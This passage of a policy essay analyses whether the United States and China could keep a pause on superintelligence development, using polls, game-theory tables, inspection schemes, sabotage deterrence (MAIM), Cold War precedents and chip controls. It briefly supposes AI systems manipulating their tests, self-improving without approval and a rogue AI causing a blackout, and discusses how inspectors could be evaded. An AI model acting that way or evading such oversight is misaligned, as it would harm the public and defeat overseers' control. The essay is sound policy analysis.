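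The three countries also expected experts to earn trust in different ways. Americans wanted numbers that would hold up in court, the British relied more on experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans wanted committees that represented all the relevant groups. Jasanoff calls such habits "civic epistemologies", meaning a public's accepted ways of testing claims to knowledge. These habits affected policy on human embryo research. In 1990 Britain allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old, while Germany prohibited it. The United States later denied it federal money but let private laboratories continue.

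A pause on training fits badly with the American habit of judging products, because it would forbid a process before there was a product to test. It would be easier to justify where people already accept that some research needs permission before it starts. Jasanoff's comparison can't show how much this difference would matter for AI, but it suggests that the same evidence of danger wouldn't persuade every government.

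France and Germany ended up with opposite policies on nuclear power. After the oil crisis of 1973, France built dozens of reactors, and it still gets around two-thirds of its electricity from them. Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Some of the difference was cultural, since many French people saw reactors as a sign of national independence, while many Germans associated them with nuclear war. Institutions also mattered. France's central government and state-owned electricity company could push the programme through despite protests. German opponents could go to court or win over regional governments, and proportional representation helped the Green party enter parliament in 1983 and the national government in 1998.

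A country's level of caution can change. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argues that from about 1960 to 1990, the United States usually had stricter rules than Europe on health and environmental risks, such as car exhaust and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After 1990, Europe was often stricter, as with genetically modified food, hormones in beef and industrial chemicals. Vogel attributes this shift to changes in public pressure, in the views of those in power, and in how much evidence officials wanted before acting.

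Vogel chose prominent cases, however. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues' *The Reality of Precaution* (2011) included an analysis of 100 risks, drawn from a much longer list, that found only a small shift towards European caution. Even a partial reversal would matter to a pause, because a country that refuses to join today might be willing in ten years, and one that signs today might lose interest well before a 20-year pause ended.

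### What people want from AI

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In a 2023 poll covered by Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in another pollster's survey, 77% chose getting AI right, even if that meant slower progress, over moving fast in spite of mistakes. The question didn't mention any benefit of speed, so the 77% figure is probably too high.

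In autumn 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a more neutral question about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said it was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

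Slowing AI is much more popular than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A person can consistently want both slower AI and an American lead only if China slows down too. An agreement binding both countries would therefore suit many of these people better than an American pause.

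Support for a halt also depends on what it would cover. Common Dreams reported that 68% of American voters backed the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, found that 60% would support outlawing AI "smarter than humans". Both results are hard to compare with the CBS survey, because a ban on superintelligence would let people keep the AI they already use.

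Few surveys have asked people in many countries the same question about a pause, but some have compared how worried people are. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across the countries. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's *AI Index* reported the same year, 83% of Chinese participants said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese participants were more urban and educated than the population, and people can like today's products and still fear superintelligence. Still, a Chinese government that wanted a pause would probably have more persuading to do at home than an American one.

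Public opinion hasn't decided US policy on an AI slowdown either. Donald Trump opposes one, mainly because he fears China will gain an advantage, and 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. But voters choose between candidates, not single policies. About four in ten trust neither party on AI, so a politician who ignores voters' wish for a slowdown may lose few votes to a rival.

### Chinese attitudes to a pause

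Chinese leaders warn about AI's risks while promoting its growth. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government called for AI to always remain under human control, but it also opposed countries obstructing one another's AI development. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can confidently accelerate without reliable brakes. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and similar applications to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. None of this amounts to support for a pause, but a government that wants AI in most of its economy could still accept a limit on more powerful models if it could keep using the ones it had.

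The Fudan researchers' response to Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown is more sceptical. It is an academic analysis, not government policy, but it suggests the objections an American proposal would have to answer. One objection concerns Anthropic's motives. The company published its proposal on June 4, 2026, three days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public and about a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion. A pause would make it harder for newcomers to catch up. The researchers add that Anthropic's best-known restrictions on military use mainly protect Americans, and they cite a report that it sent engineers to help an American intelligence agency design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably suspect the company wanted to stop China's progress more than its own.

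They also doubt that a pause is practical. Missile silos are visible from outside, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and new algorithms are even harder to detect. Models change within months or weeks, so several generations might appear while diplomats were still negotiating. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, far too many for one agreement to cover.

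The last objection is overstated for now, since few of these groups have the chips to train a frontier model. Secret progress on algorithms is a more serious problem, especially during a long pause.

The researchers conclude more broadly that no state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily, and that company initiatives are unlikely to solve global safety problems without state enforcement. This is close to the reasoning behind step 3, but they don't call for an authority above states.

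Some prominent Chinese scientists are more willing to accept limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. If governments strictly enforced this rule, it would rule out much of the automated research that pause advocates fear most. But Yao and Zhang don't make policy, and the Chinese government has not made their proposal a condition for continuing development.

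### Would a democracy or an autocracy stop first?

An autocracy's leaders can order companies to stop without winning a vote, even if investors lose billions. China did this when it banned cryptocurrency mining, though enforcement was patchy. An autocrat may also have a personal reason to stop AI, if it might help opponents organise or become powerful enough to replace him. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that insecure rulers, who are common in autocracies, are the most likely to hold a technology back.

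An autocrat who can stop AI without asking anyone can also restart it without asking anyone, and in secret. Few people inside the country could safely expose the violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years under similar conditions. If the leader badly underestimates the danger, officials may be afraid to say so.

Democracies give opponents of a technology more chances to block it, through elections, courts, regulators and local governments. Democracies can also act quickly after a shock. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors offline for three months, and those reactors never restarted. Journalists, opposition parties and whistleblowers also make it harder for a democratic government to cheat on a promise.

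The same openness lets companies lobby against a pause and lets the next government abandon it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, intense political competition makes leaders adopt new technology, because voters punish them for missing out on growth. That assumes voters want the technology. American voters now say they want AI to slow down, so competition could lead politicians to slow AI instead if voters began to choose candidates on that issue. So far, most of the pressure on American leaders seems to come from the industry and the fear of China.

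An autocracy might well announce a stop more quickly, but other countries would find a democracy's stop easier to believe. This would complicate a pause between the United States and China. Beijing could see an American halt in press reports and the companies' accounts, but would have to worry that the next election might reverse it. Washington would worry more that AI development was continuing in China where it couldn't see it.

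## Whether the United States and China could keep to a pause with no power above them

Suppose the United States and China have both stopped building more capable AI, and no authority could punish either for starting again. Whether each government keeps the pause depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, how much it wants to be the only one to have it, and what it suspects the other is doing.

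### When breaking a pause pays

Let p be the chance, in a government's own view, that building superintelligence kills everyone. Let V be what the government would gain by building it alone and surviving, and D what it would lose if everyone died. If staying in the pause counts as zero, breaking it is worth

(1 − p) × V − p × D

Breaking the pause has a positive expected value only when p, the risk of extinction, is below V/(V + D), where V is the value of winning and D is the harm of extinction. If extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 5% would then break the pause, while one that puts it at 15% would keep it even if it was sure it wouldn't be caught.

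| How bad extinction is, compared with how good winning is | Breaking the pause pays if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| A ninth as bad | 90% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 5 times as bad | 17% |
| 10 times as bad | 9% |
| 100 times as bad | 1% |

The first row describes the ruler in the earlier example who would take a 90% risk of death to become ten times richer. His possible gain is nine times his possible loss. Most leaders probably belong further down the table, but nobody can look up the ratio for a particular president. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% is so close to the limit in the fourth row that a small change in either number would reverse the decision.

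*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, in which each would rather both held back and would race only if it expected the other to. If so, a mutual pause and a mutual race can both be stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. People who think a pause is hopeless usually describe a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

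In this example, which uses invented numbers, extinction is again ten times as bad as winning is good, and losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good. Each side has an even chance of winning a race, but the risk of extinction is a quarter higher than if one country built alone, because both cut corners. One government puts the risk from a country building alone at 15%. If the rival is keeping the pause, breaking it means an expected loss of 0.65V, so the government keeps the pause too. If the rival is secretly building, keeping the pause means an expected loss of 2.35V and racing means a loss of only 1.88V, so the government races. The table shows how much suspicion of secret building a pause can survive.

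| Believed risk if one country builds alone | What the government does |
|---|---|
| 5% | Builds, whatever it thinks the rival is doing |
| 10% | Keeps the pause if it sees less than a 13% chance that the rival is cheating |
| 15% | Keeps the pause if that chance is below 58% |
| 20% | Keeps the pause if that chance is below 80% |
| 30% | Never builds, even if it is certain the rival is cheating |

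The more dangerous the American and Chinese governments both believe superintelligence to be, the less they need anyone to enforce a pause. People who favor a single enforcer tend to be the most frightened of superintelligence, but if both governments shared that fear, they would have the least need for an enforcer. The dispute is therefore over whether both governments will come to share it.

The pause fails if even one government doubts the danger. If Washington puts the risk of extinction at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing builds, and once Washington is sure of this, it builds too. Each government's choice also depends on how bad it thinks losing to its rival would be. At a 15% risk of extinction, a government that thinks losing would be half as bad as extinction will keep to the pause only if it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below 22%, down from 58%.

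A pause could also become harder to keep as it succeeds. If the risk started at 20% and safety research cut it by a tenth of its current level each year, it would fall below 9% after about seven and a half years, and each government would then be tempted to resume development before the other. If they saw this coming, they could agree to lift the pause together. But if the world ought to wait until the risk is 1%, fear alone won't keep the pause in place that long. An enforcer would then help even if both governments were thoroughly frightened at the start.

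Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work through a more detailed game. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the states are about what superintelligence takes to build. Four situations can result:

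- *Safe Harmony.* Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- *Trust.* A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the 15% example above.
- *Subversion.* The leader pauses, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races.
- *Preemption.* Both race, even if both expect it to end badly.

Preemption is most likely when the United States and China are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less advantage and when neither side is sure it could win. Subversion deserves more attention than it gets, because the American lead is only months and the country that is behind might well prefer a risky chance of winning to certain second place.

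Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, but they think it is growing because surveys and public statements show more concern about losing control of AI. That evidence is mostly about researchers and ordinary people, though, and the two countries' presidents would decide whether to keep to a pause.

### Do the two governments see the same game?

Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to welcome AI arms control and then cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles.

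The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason to take them seriously. But their argument assumes that Beijing wants superintelligence and isn't much afraid of it. A Chinese leader who expected superintelligence to kill him would gain nothing by cheating, even if cheating were easy. The difference in the rule of law does matter in the middle rows of the table, where a government keeps the pause only if it trusts its rival.

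*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that so far only the United States seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. It warns that by goading China into a race, the United States would risk losing, starting a war that could turn nuclear, or letting superintelligence escape everyone's control. If that is right, American leaders could remove much of the danger by not starting the race. Some evidence against this view comes from Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese technology company Alibaba and announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba isn't the Chinese government, but the government has not told it to stop.

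### Inspectors inside AI companies

Each country could reduce the other's suspicion by letting it check that the pause is being kept. Many people assume these checks must wait for new technology, because no government would accept monitoring that exposed its secrets, and the devices that could monitor chips without revealing secrets aren't yet secure. A state that wanted to cheat could extract the devices' cryptographic keys or use lasers to flip individual bits inside them.

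Two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, think governments could send inspectors instead of using the devices. Choussat and Khoja (2026) call this "whole-lab inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Chinese inspectors would work inside American AI companies and American inspectors inside Chinese ones. They would walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read (but not alter) internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. Companies already collect most of this, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search the records and pass anything odd to a human.

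Inspectors with this much access could enforce finer rules than a limit on computing power. They could check which jobs use the most chips and whether those jobs are research on more capable AI. They could also cap how long agents work unsupervised, or allow further training in medicine but not in hacking. Choussat and Khoja expect such inspections to support many years of delay, during which engineers could build better tools.

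They answer the worry about trade secrets by saying that AI companies hardly have any. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, spies bribe insiders, and any state that wants a company's methods can probably steal them. This is a fair point about leaks in general, but if inspections leaked more than spies already do, they would help the country that was behind catch up. In the game Roussel and colleagues describe, the temptation to sprint is greatest when the players are nearly equal. An American president would give up some of his lead for a better view of China, and if the pause then collapsed, he would be worse off than before.

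Inspections can help preserve a pause even if they miss some cheating. Suppose Washington puts the risk from superintelligence at 10%, would therefore tolerate up to a 13% chance that China is cheating, and initially sees a 30% chance that China has a secret project. If inspectors had an 80% chance of finding such a project and found nothing, Washington's estimate would fall to 8% and the pause would survive. If they had only a 50% chance of finding it, the estimate would fall to 18% and the pause would break. In this example, inspectors need to be able to detect about two-thirds of secret projects. If Washington put the risk from superintelligence at 20%, the pause would survive without inspections.

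A government that wanted to cheat would keep the forbidden project away from inspectors. It could use a military laboratory with a few hundred trusted people. Choussat and Khoja would look for such projects much as MIRI would, through sales records and electricity use, but would add satellite images. These methods should expose a very large project. They would be less useful against the million or so advanced chips that investigators may be unable to trace, and would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a cheat needed.

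Katzke and Futerman are optimistic here for a different reason. They say arms inspections have worked best when the weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian equipment and wasn't integrated into the economy, and they think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That seems doubtful, because AI companies build their most advanced systems on the chips they use to serve customers, and they sell those systems. A project would be easy to distinguish only if a government had separated it from ordinary business, as it might to keep the project secret.

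The precedent most people cite is the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union began making of each other's missile bases in the late 1980s. Those inspectors counted objects, but an inspector in an AI company would have to judge whether an experiment was safety research or a forbidden improvement, and the same experiment can be both. No rival governments have tried inspections like this, so nobody knows how often inspectors would catch a well-hidden violation, or how long the arrangement would last after the first accusation of spying.

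Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a way to reduce such arguments. She is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead risk work at the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering. Under her plan, Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or getting much better at manipulating its tests. When the signs appeared, both would stop specified kinds of work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and to do the cheater more harm than good. Her plan would probably be easier to negotiate than an immediate pause, because neither side has to give up anything on signing. But the governments would have to agree that a warning sign had appeared when one of them might be close to winning.

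### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If inspections fail, each country could threaten to wreck the other's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed this and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage its project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, launch open cyberattacks or bomb the data centre. The three thought something like this already existed, because large AI projects are so easy to damage.

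MAIM requires no treaty, no trust and no power above the two countries. A government that could sabotage a cheat's project would also have less reason to join the race when it suspected cheating. But sabotage is a weaker deterrent than it seems. In the earlier game, a government that puts the risk at 5% values breaking the pause at 0.45 V. If sabotage stopped half of all projects and did no other harm, the attempt would still be worth 0.225 V. To make cheating unattractive, each successful attack would have to do other damage worth nearly half as much as superintelligence, and an attack that destructive might start a war.

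Critics have also attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and no agreed point separates an ordinary product from a bid for domination. A government may wait too long for proof, or it may bomb a company that was only training a better search engine. It also has to know that a project exists, so secrecy is as much of a problem for it as for inspectors. Sabotage delays a project without removing the knowledge behind it, so the victim can rebuild underground or spread the work over many sites.

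The most worrying difference between MAIM and mutual assured destruction is timing. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it doesn't have to hurry, but under MAIM it has to attack before its rival finishes its AI project. That brings back the danger in Bostrom's "safe first strike".

Katzke and Futerman treat preventive attacks as a danger of racing. A nuclear power whose deterrent was about to become useless might judge that a limited strike, with conventional weapons or malware, was safer than letting a rival finish building superintelligence. It would be betting that the rival would limit its retaliation too. They think a country could race without provoking such a strike only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence is for, the project stayed secret, or its rivals thought they could still win.

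Choussat and Khoja propose sabotage and export controls only as a fallback if either side refuses inspectors or expels them. That seems the right role for these measures, because the threat of them gives each government a reason to keep admitting inspectors. Relying on the threat alone would leave two frightened nuclear powers, each guessing what the other was doing.

### The industry's calls for a slowdown

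On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. They may have been able to do so in the middle of a race because the employees were asking for the means to slow down and not yet for a pause.

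Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In Wagman's summary, he wants action first inside the companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace. None of this was a call for a global pause, which Amodei opposes.

The essay was also a poor opening offer to Beijing. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei asked governments not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones (a practice called distillation). He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", since a bigger lead gives American companies more time to be careful. But to a Chinese official, the plan asks China to help slow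 the race while also trying to weaken China's position in it.

*China Daily*, a state newspaper, dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who leads the consultancy's research on technology policy, says China takes the risks seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Donald Trump also attacked Amodei's essay.

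### What the two governments have agreed so far

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on four people who were there, reports that the Chinese delegation treated the American fear of runaway AI as academic and quickly moved on to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Still, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

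Seth Center, who led the American delegation, now sees some reasons for hope. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he says that more Chinese researchers take the danger seriously, that China's leaders discuss it more openly, and that having several capable models has made them more confident. But he also thinks Beijing might see American doubts as an opportunity to keep selling its own models around the world while Americans argued among themselves.

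The United States and China can draw different lessons from the same history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recounts telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. By his account, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

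The Trump administration showed little interest in such talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the agreement doesn't limit either side's AI development and includes no verification or enforcement.

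Their November meeting in Shenzhen, the third of the year, produced even less in writing. Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

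During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and called the technology "almost completely good". That view belongs in the first row of the suspicion table, where inspections make no difference. Xi has spoken more cautiously in public, but promising human control requires little of him, and he hasn't offered to slow anything down.

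An agreement about incidents is still worth having. If an AI system attacked Chinese power stations from an American data centre, a phone call might prevent a war. Each honest report would also give the other side some evidence about p, the number the game depends on. Schaefer doubts that China would be so open. She expects it to close itself off and keep quiet after a serious security incident, much as it did early in the Covid pandemic.

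### Pressure, or a disaster

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both. The game gives some support to both claims. If being frozen in second place would hurt a country half as much as winning would help it, the country breaks the pause at any risk below 14%, instead of 9%. If breaking the pause would bring sanctions that hurt the country half as much as winning would help it, the limit drops from 9% to about 5%.

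Washington has started to apply pressure, although not to secure a pause. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If the rule works, it could widen the American lead enough to hurt China far more than a diplomatic concession would help it, and Washington would have something valuable to offer in lifting the rule.

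But China can retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths used in missiles and drones, and American data centres use many Chinese components. For now it is being patient. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, though a Commerce Ministry researcher said it still had many options. American pressure could get Beijing to negotiate. It could also confirm the suspicion that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back, and a government that signed under pressure would need closer monitoring afterwards.

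Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, have asked leading arms control negotiators about the prospects for a US–China treaty on AI. The negotiators don't expect one if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes two-thirds of the senators present. Presidents can make deals without the Senate, but the next president can drop them just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018.

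The Harris brothers expect a disaster to change the politics. In Jeremie Harris's example, a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month, and two million of them die. Trump then meets Xi and needs to be certain that China will stop, but the technology to verify this doesn't exist yet. The brothers want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready before then. Choussat and Khoja would say that inspectors could start at once. They may be right about the declared laboratories, where most of the danger would be in the first weeks. The Harrises' worry applies more to hidden projects and to later years.

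A catastrophe that both governments witnessed could persuade them to keep a pause, because it would raise both their estimates of the risk at the same time, which inspections and sanctions can't do. But waiting for one is a terrible plan, since the first serious disaster might kill everyone. Until something persuades them, a single enforcer would have to come to power without their consent, because governments that aren't frightened enough to keep a pause would hardly be frightened enough to accept a ruler.

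## How one power could come to control AI worldwide

A single enforcer could come to power in four ways. States could create one by agreement. A much stronger state could impose one by threatening war. The countries that make AI chips could refuse to supply anyone who broke the pause. Or whoever first built very powerful AI could use it to overrule everybody else. The years after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, provide evidence about the first two.

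### Agreement: the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Its expert advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections wouldn't be enough. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished that March, proposed that a new United Nations authority own and run all mining and refining of the materials for atomic bombs, and that nobody else do atomic work with military uses. Countries could still have power plants, fuelled with material that the authority had altered so that it couldn't go into a bomb. (The experts believed this was possible, but it isn't.)

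In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain that the authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would eventually have handed over its factories and then its bombs, but the report set no date for the country to stop making bombs.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch toughened it by proposing to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to threaten violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation instead, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch's version came much closer to a single enforcer on paper, but punishing the Soviet Union would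 have meant war whether or not it had a veto.

The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, under which countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and punish their own violators, and the veto would remain. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it. The talks continued, but the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and stopped in November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

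Soviet leaders had good reasons to be suspicious. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before he decided whether to continue negotiating. Inspectors could also have identified targets for American bombers. A Soviet physicist who advised the negotiators predicted that any international authority would probably be American in practice.

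Stalin also wanted his own bomb. Historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control, and Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given up his own weapon. American support for international control was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

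In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a problem that goodwill might not have solved, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They think better diplomacy probably wouldn't have been enough, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two sides being equally strong.

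China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946. That might make the last condition seem encouraging, but in the game that Roussel and colleagues describe, both sides are also most likely to race when they are nearly equal.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the plan got as far as it did. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only nuclear power, had officially proposed giving up its monopoly, and even some hawks supported the idea. But the proposal followed a catastrophic war and the destruction of two cities. AI's dangers are harder to picture, its development is harder to monitor, and private companies own most of the technology. A state also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, whereas more capable AI may keep adding to its power.

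One failed negotiation can't prove that states will never agree to an authority above them. But Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. This fits the nuclear record, since states never created the international authority Oppenheimer proposed but did create the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

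### War: Bertrand Russell's argument

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the world should have an authority like this even if the Soviet Union refused. In December 1947 he told an audience in London that another world war would probably end all life if either side had atomic bombs. He called a ban on making them "futile", according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. He reasoned that the controls in the Acheson-Lilienthal report might work in peacetime, but that once a war started, only a world government with a monopoly on the major weapons could stop countries from making bombs (The Spectator, 1947).

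This is an early version of step 3, and a pause by agreement does have this weakness. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, for example, each would have much more reason to want superintelligence and would probably expel the other's inspectors.

Russell was also unusually frank about how to create the world government. In a letter of May 1948, quoted in BRACERS, the catalogue of his papers at McMaster University, he said he had urged countries that favoured international control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and admitted inspectors. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. Blitz (2002) argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that he proposed a conditional threat to prevent war. The difference seems small, because Russell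 added in the letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

Several American generals and journalists also favoured using force before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but the government never did. The American monopoly was of limited use. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. They expected a war to kill millions of Soviets and perhaps millions of people in allied countries, and to leave Europe under Soviet occupation for at least a year. The American public was also tired of fighting.

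American officials also thought they had plenty of time. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But in a war plan called Pincher, American military planners still assumed that the monopoly on the atomic bomb would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union ended it by testing its first bomb in August 1949, and public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950.

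A country leading in AI could make the same mistake. A government confident in its lead sees little need to threaten anyone, and by the time it is frightened, its rival may be too strong. Russell's method would also be far more dangerous now. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1948, whereas China could answer an attack by destroying American cities. The United States would need a new monopoly of some kind to impose a pause on China by force.

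### Chips

The United States and its allies come closest to a monopoly in the supply of advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using that supply to enforce international safety rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members wouldn't export large numbers of advanced chips to any country that broke the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. Because so few firms can make the chips and the machines used to produce them, only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively.

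Members could also require a remote off switch in each chip, as Plan A would. Engineers still have to finish developing the switch, and it would apply only to new chips. If it worked, suppliers could switch off these chips even after selling them, which would give them much more power than an ordinary export ban does.

A country that imports all its advanced chips would find this hard to resist. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent such limits. But the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so Washington can't threaten to cut China off, though it can offer to resume supply. Belfield counts that offer as an advantage of the scheme, since the present controls give China no comparable way to regain access.

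The controls have hurt China, but it is still competing. After more than three years of them, estimates still put it only six to eight months behind the United States. China might have been closer without the controls, but for a pause to work, they would have to do far more than preserve a small gap.

An embargo also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a country limited to a tenth of the computing power now needed to train a dangerous model could train it after about two years, if it could get the new algorithms. With a hundredth, it would take about four years. An embargo therefore only delays such a model, and someone still has to slow research or reach an agreement before the delay ends.

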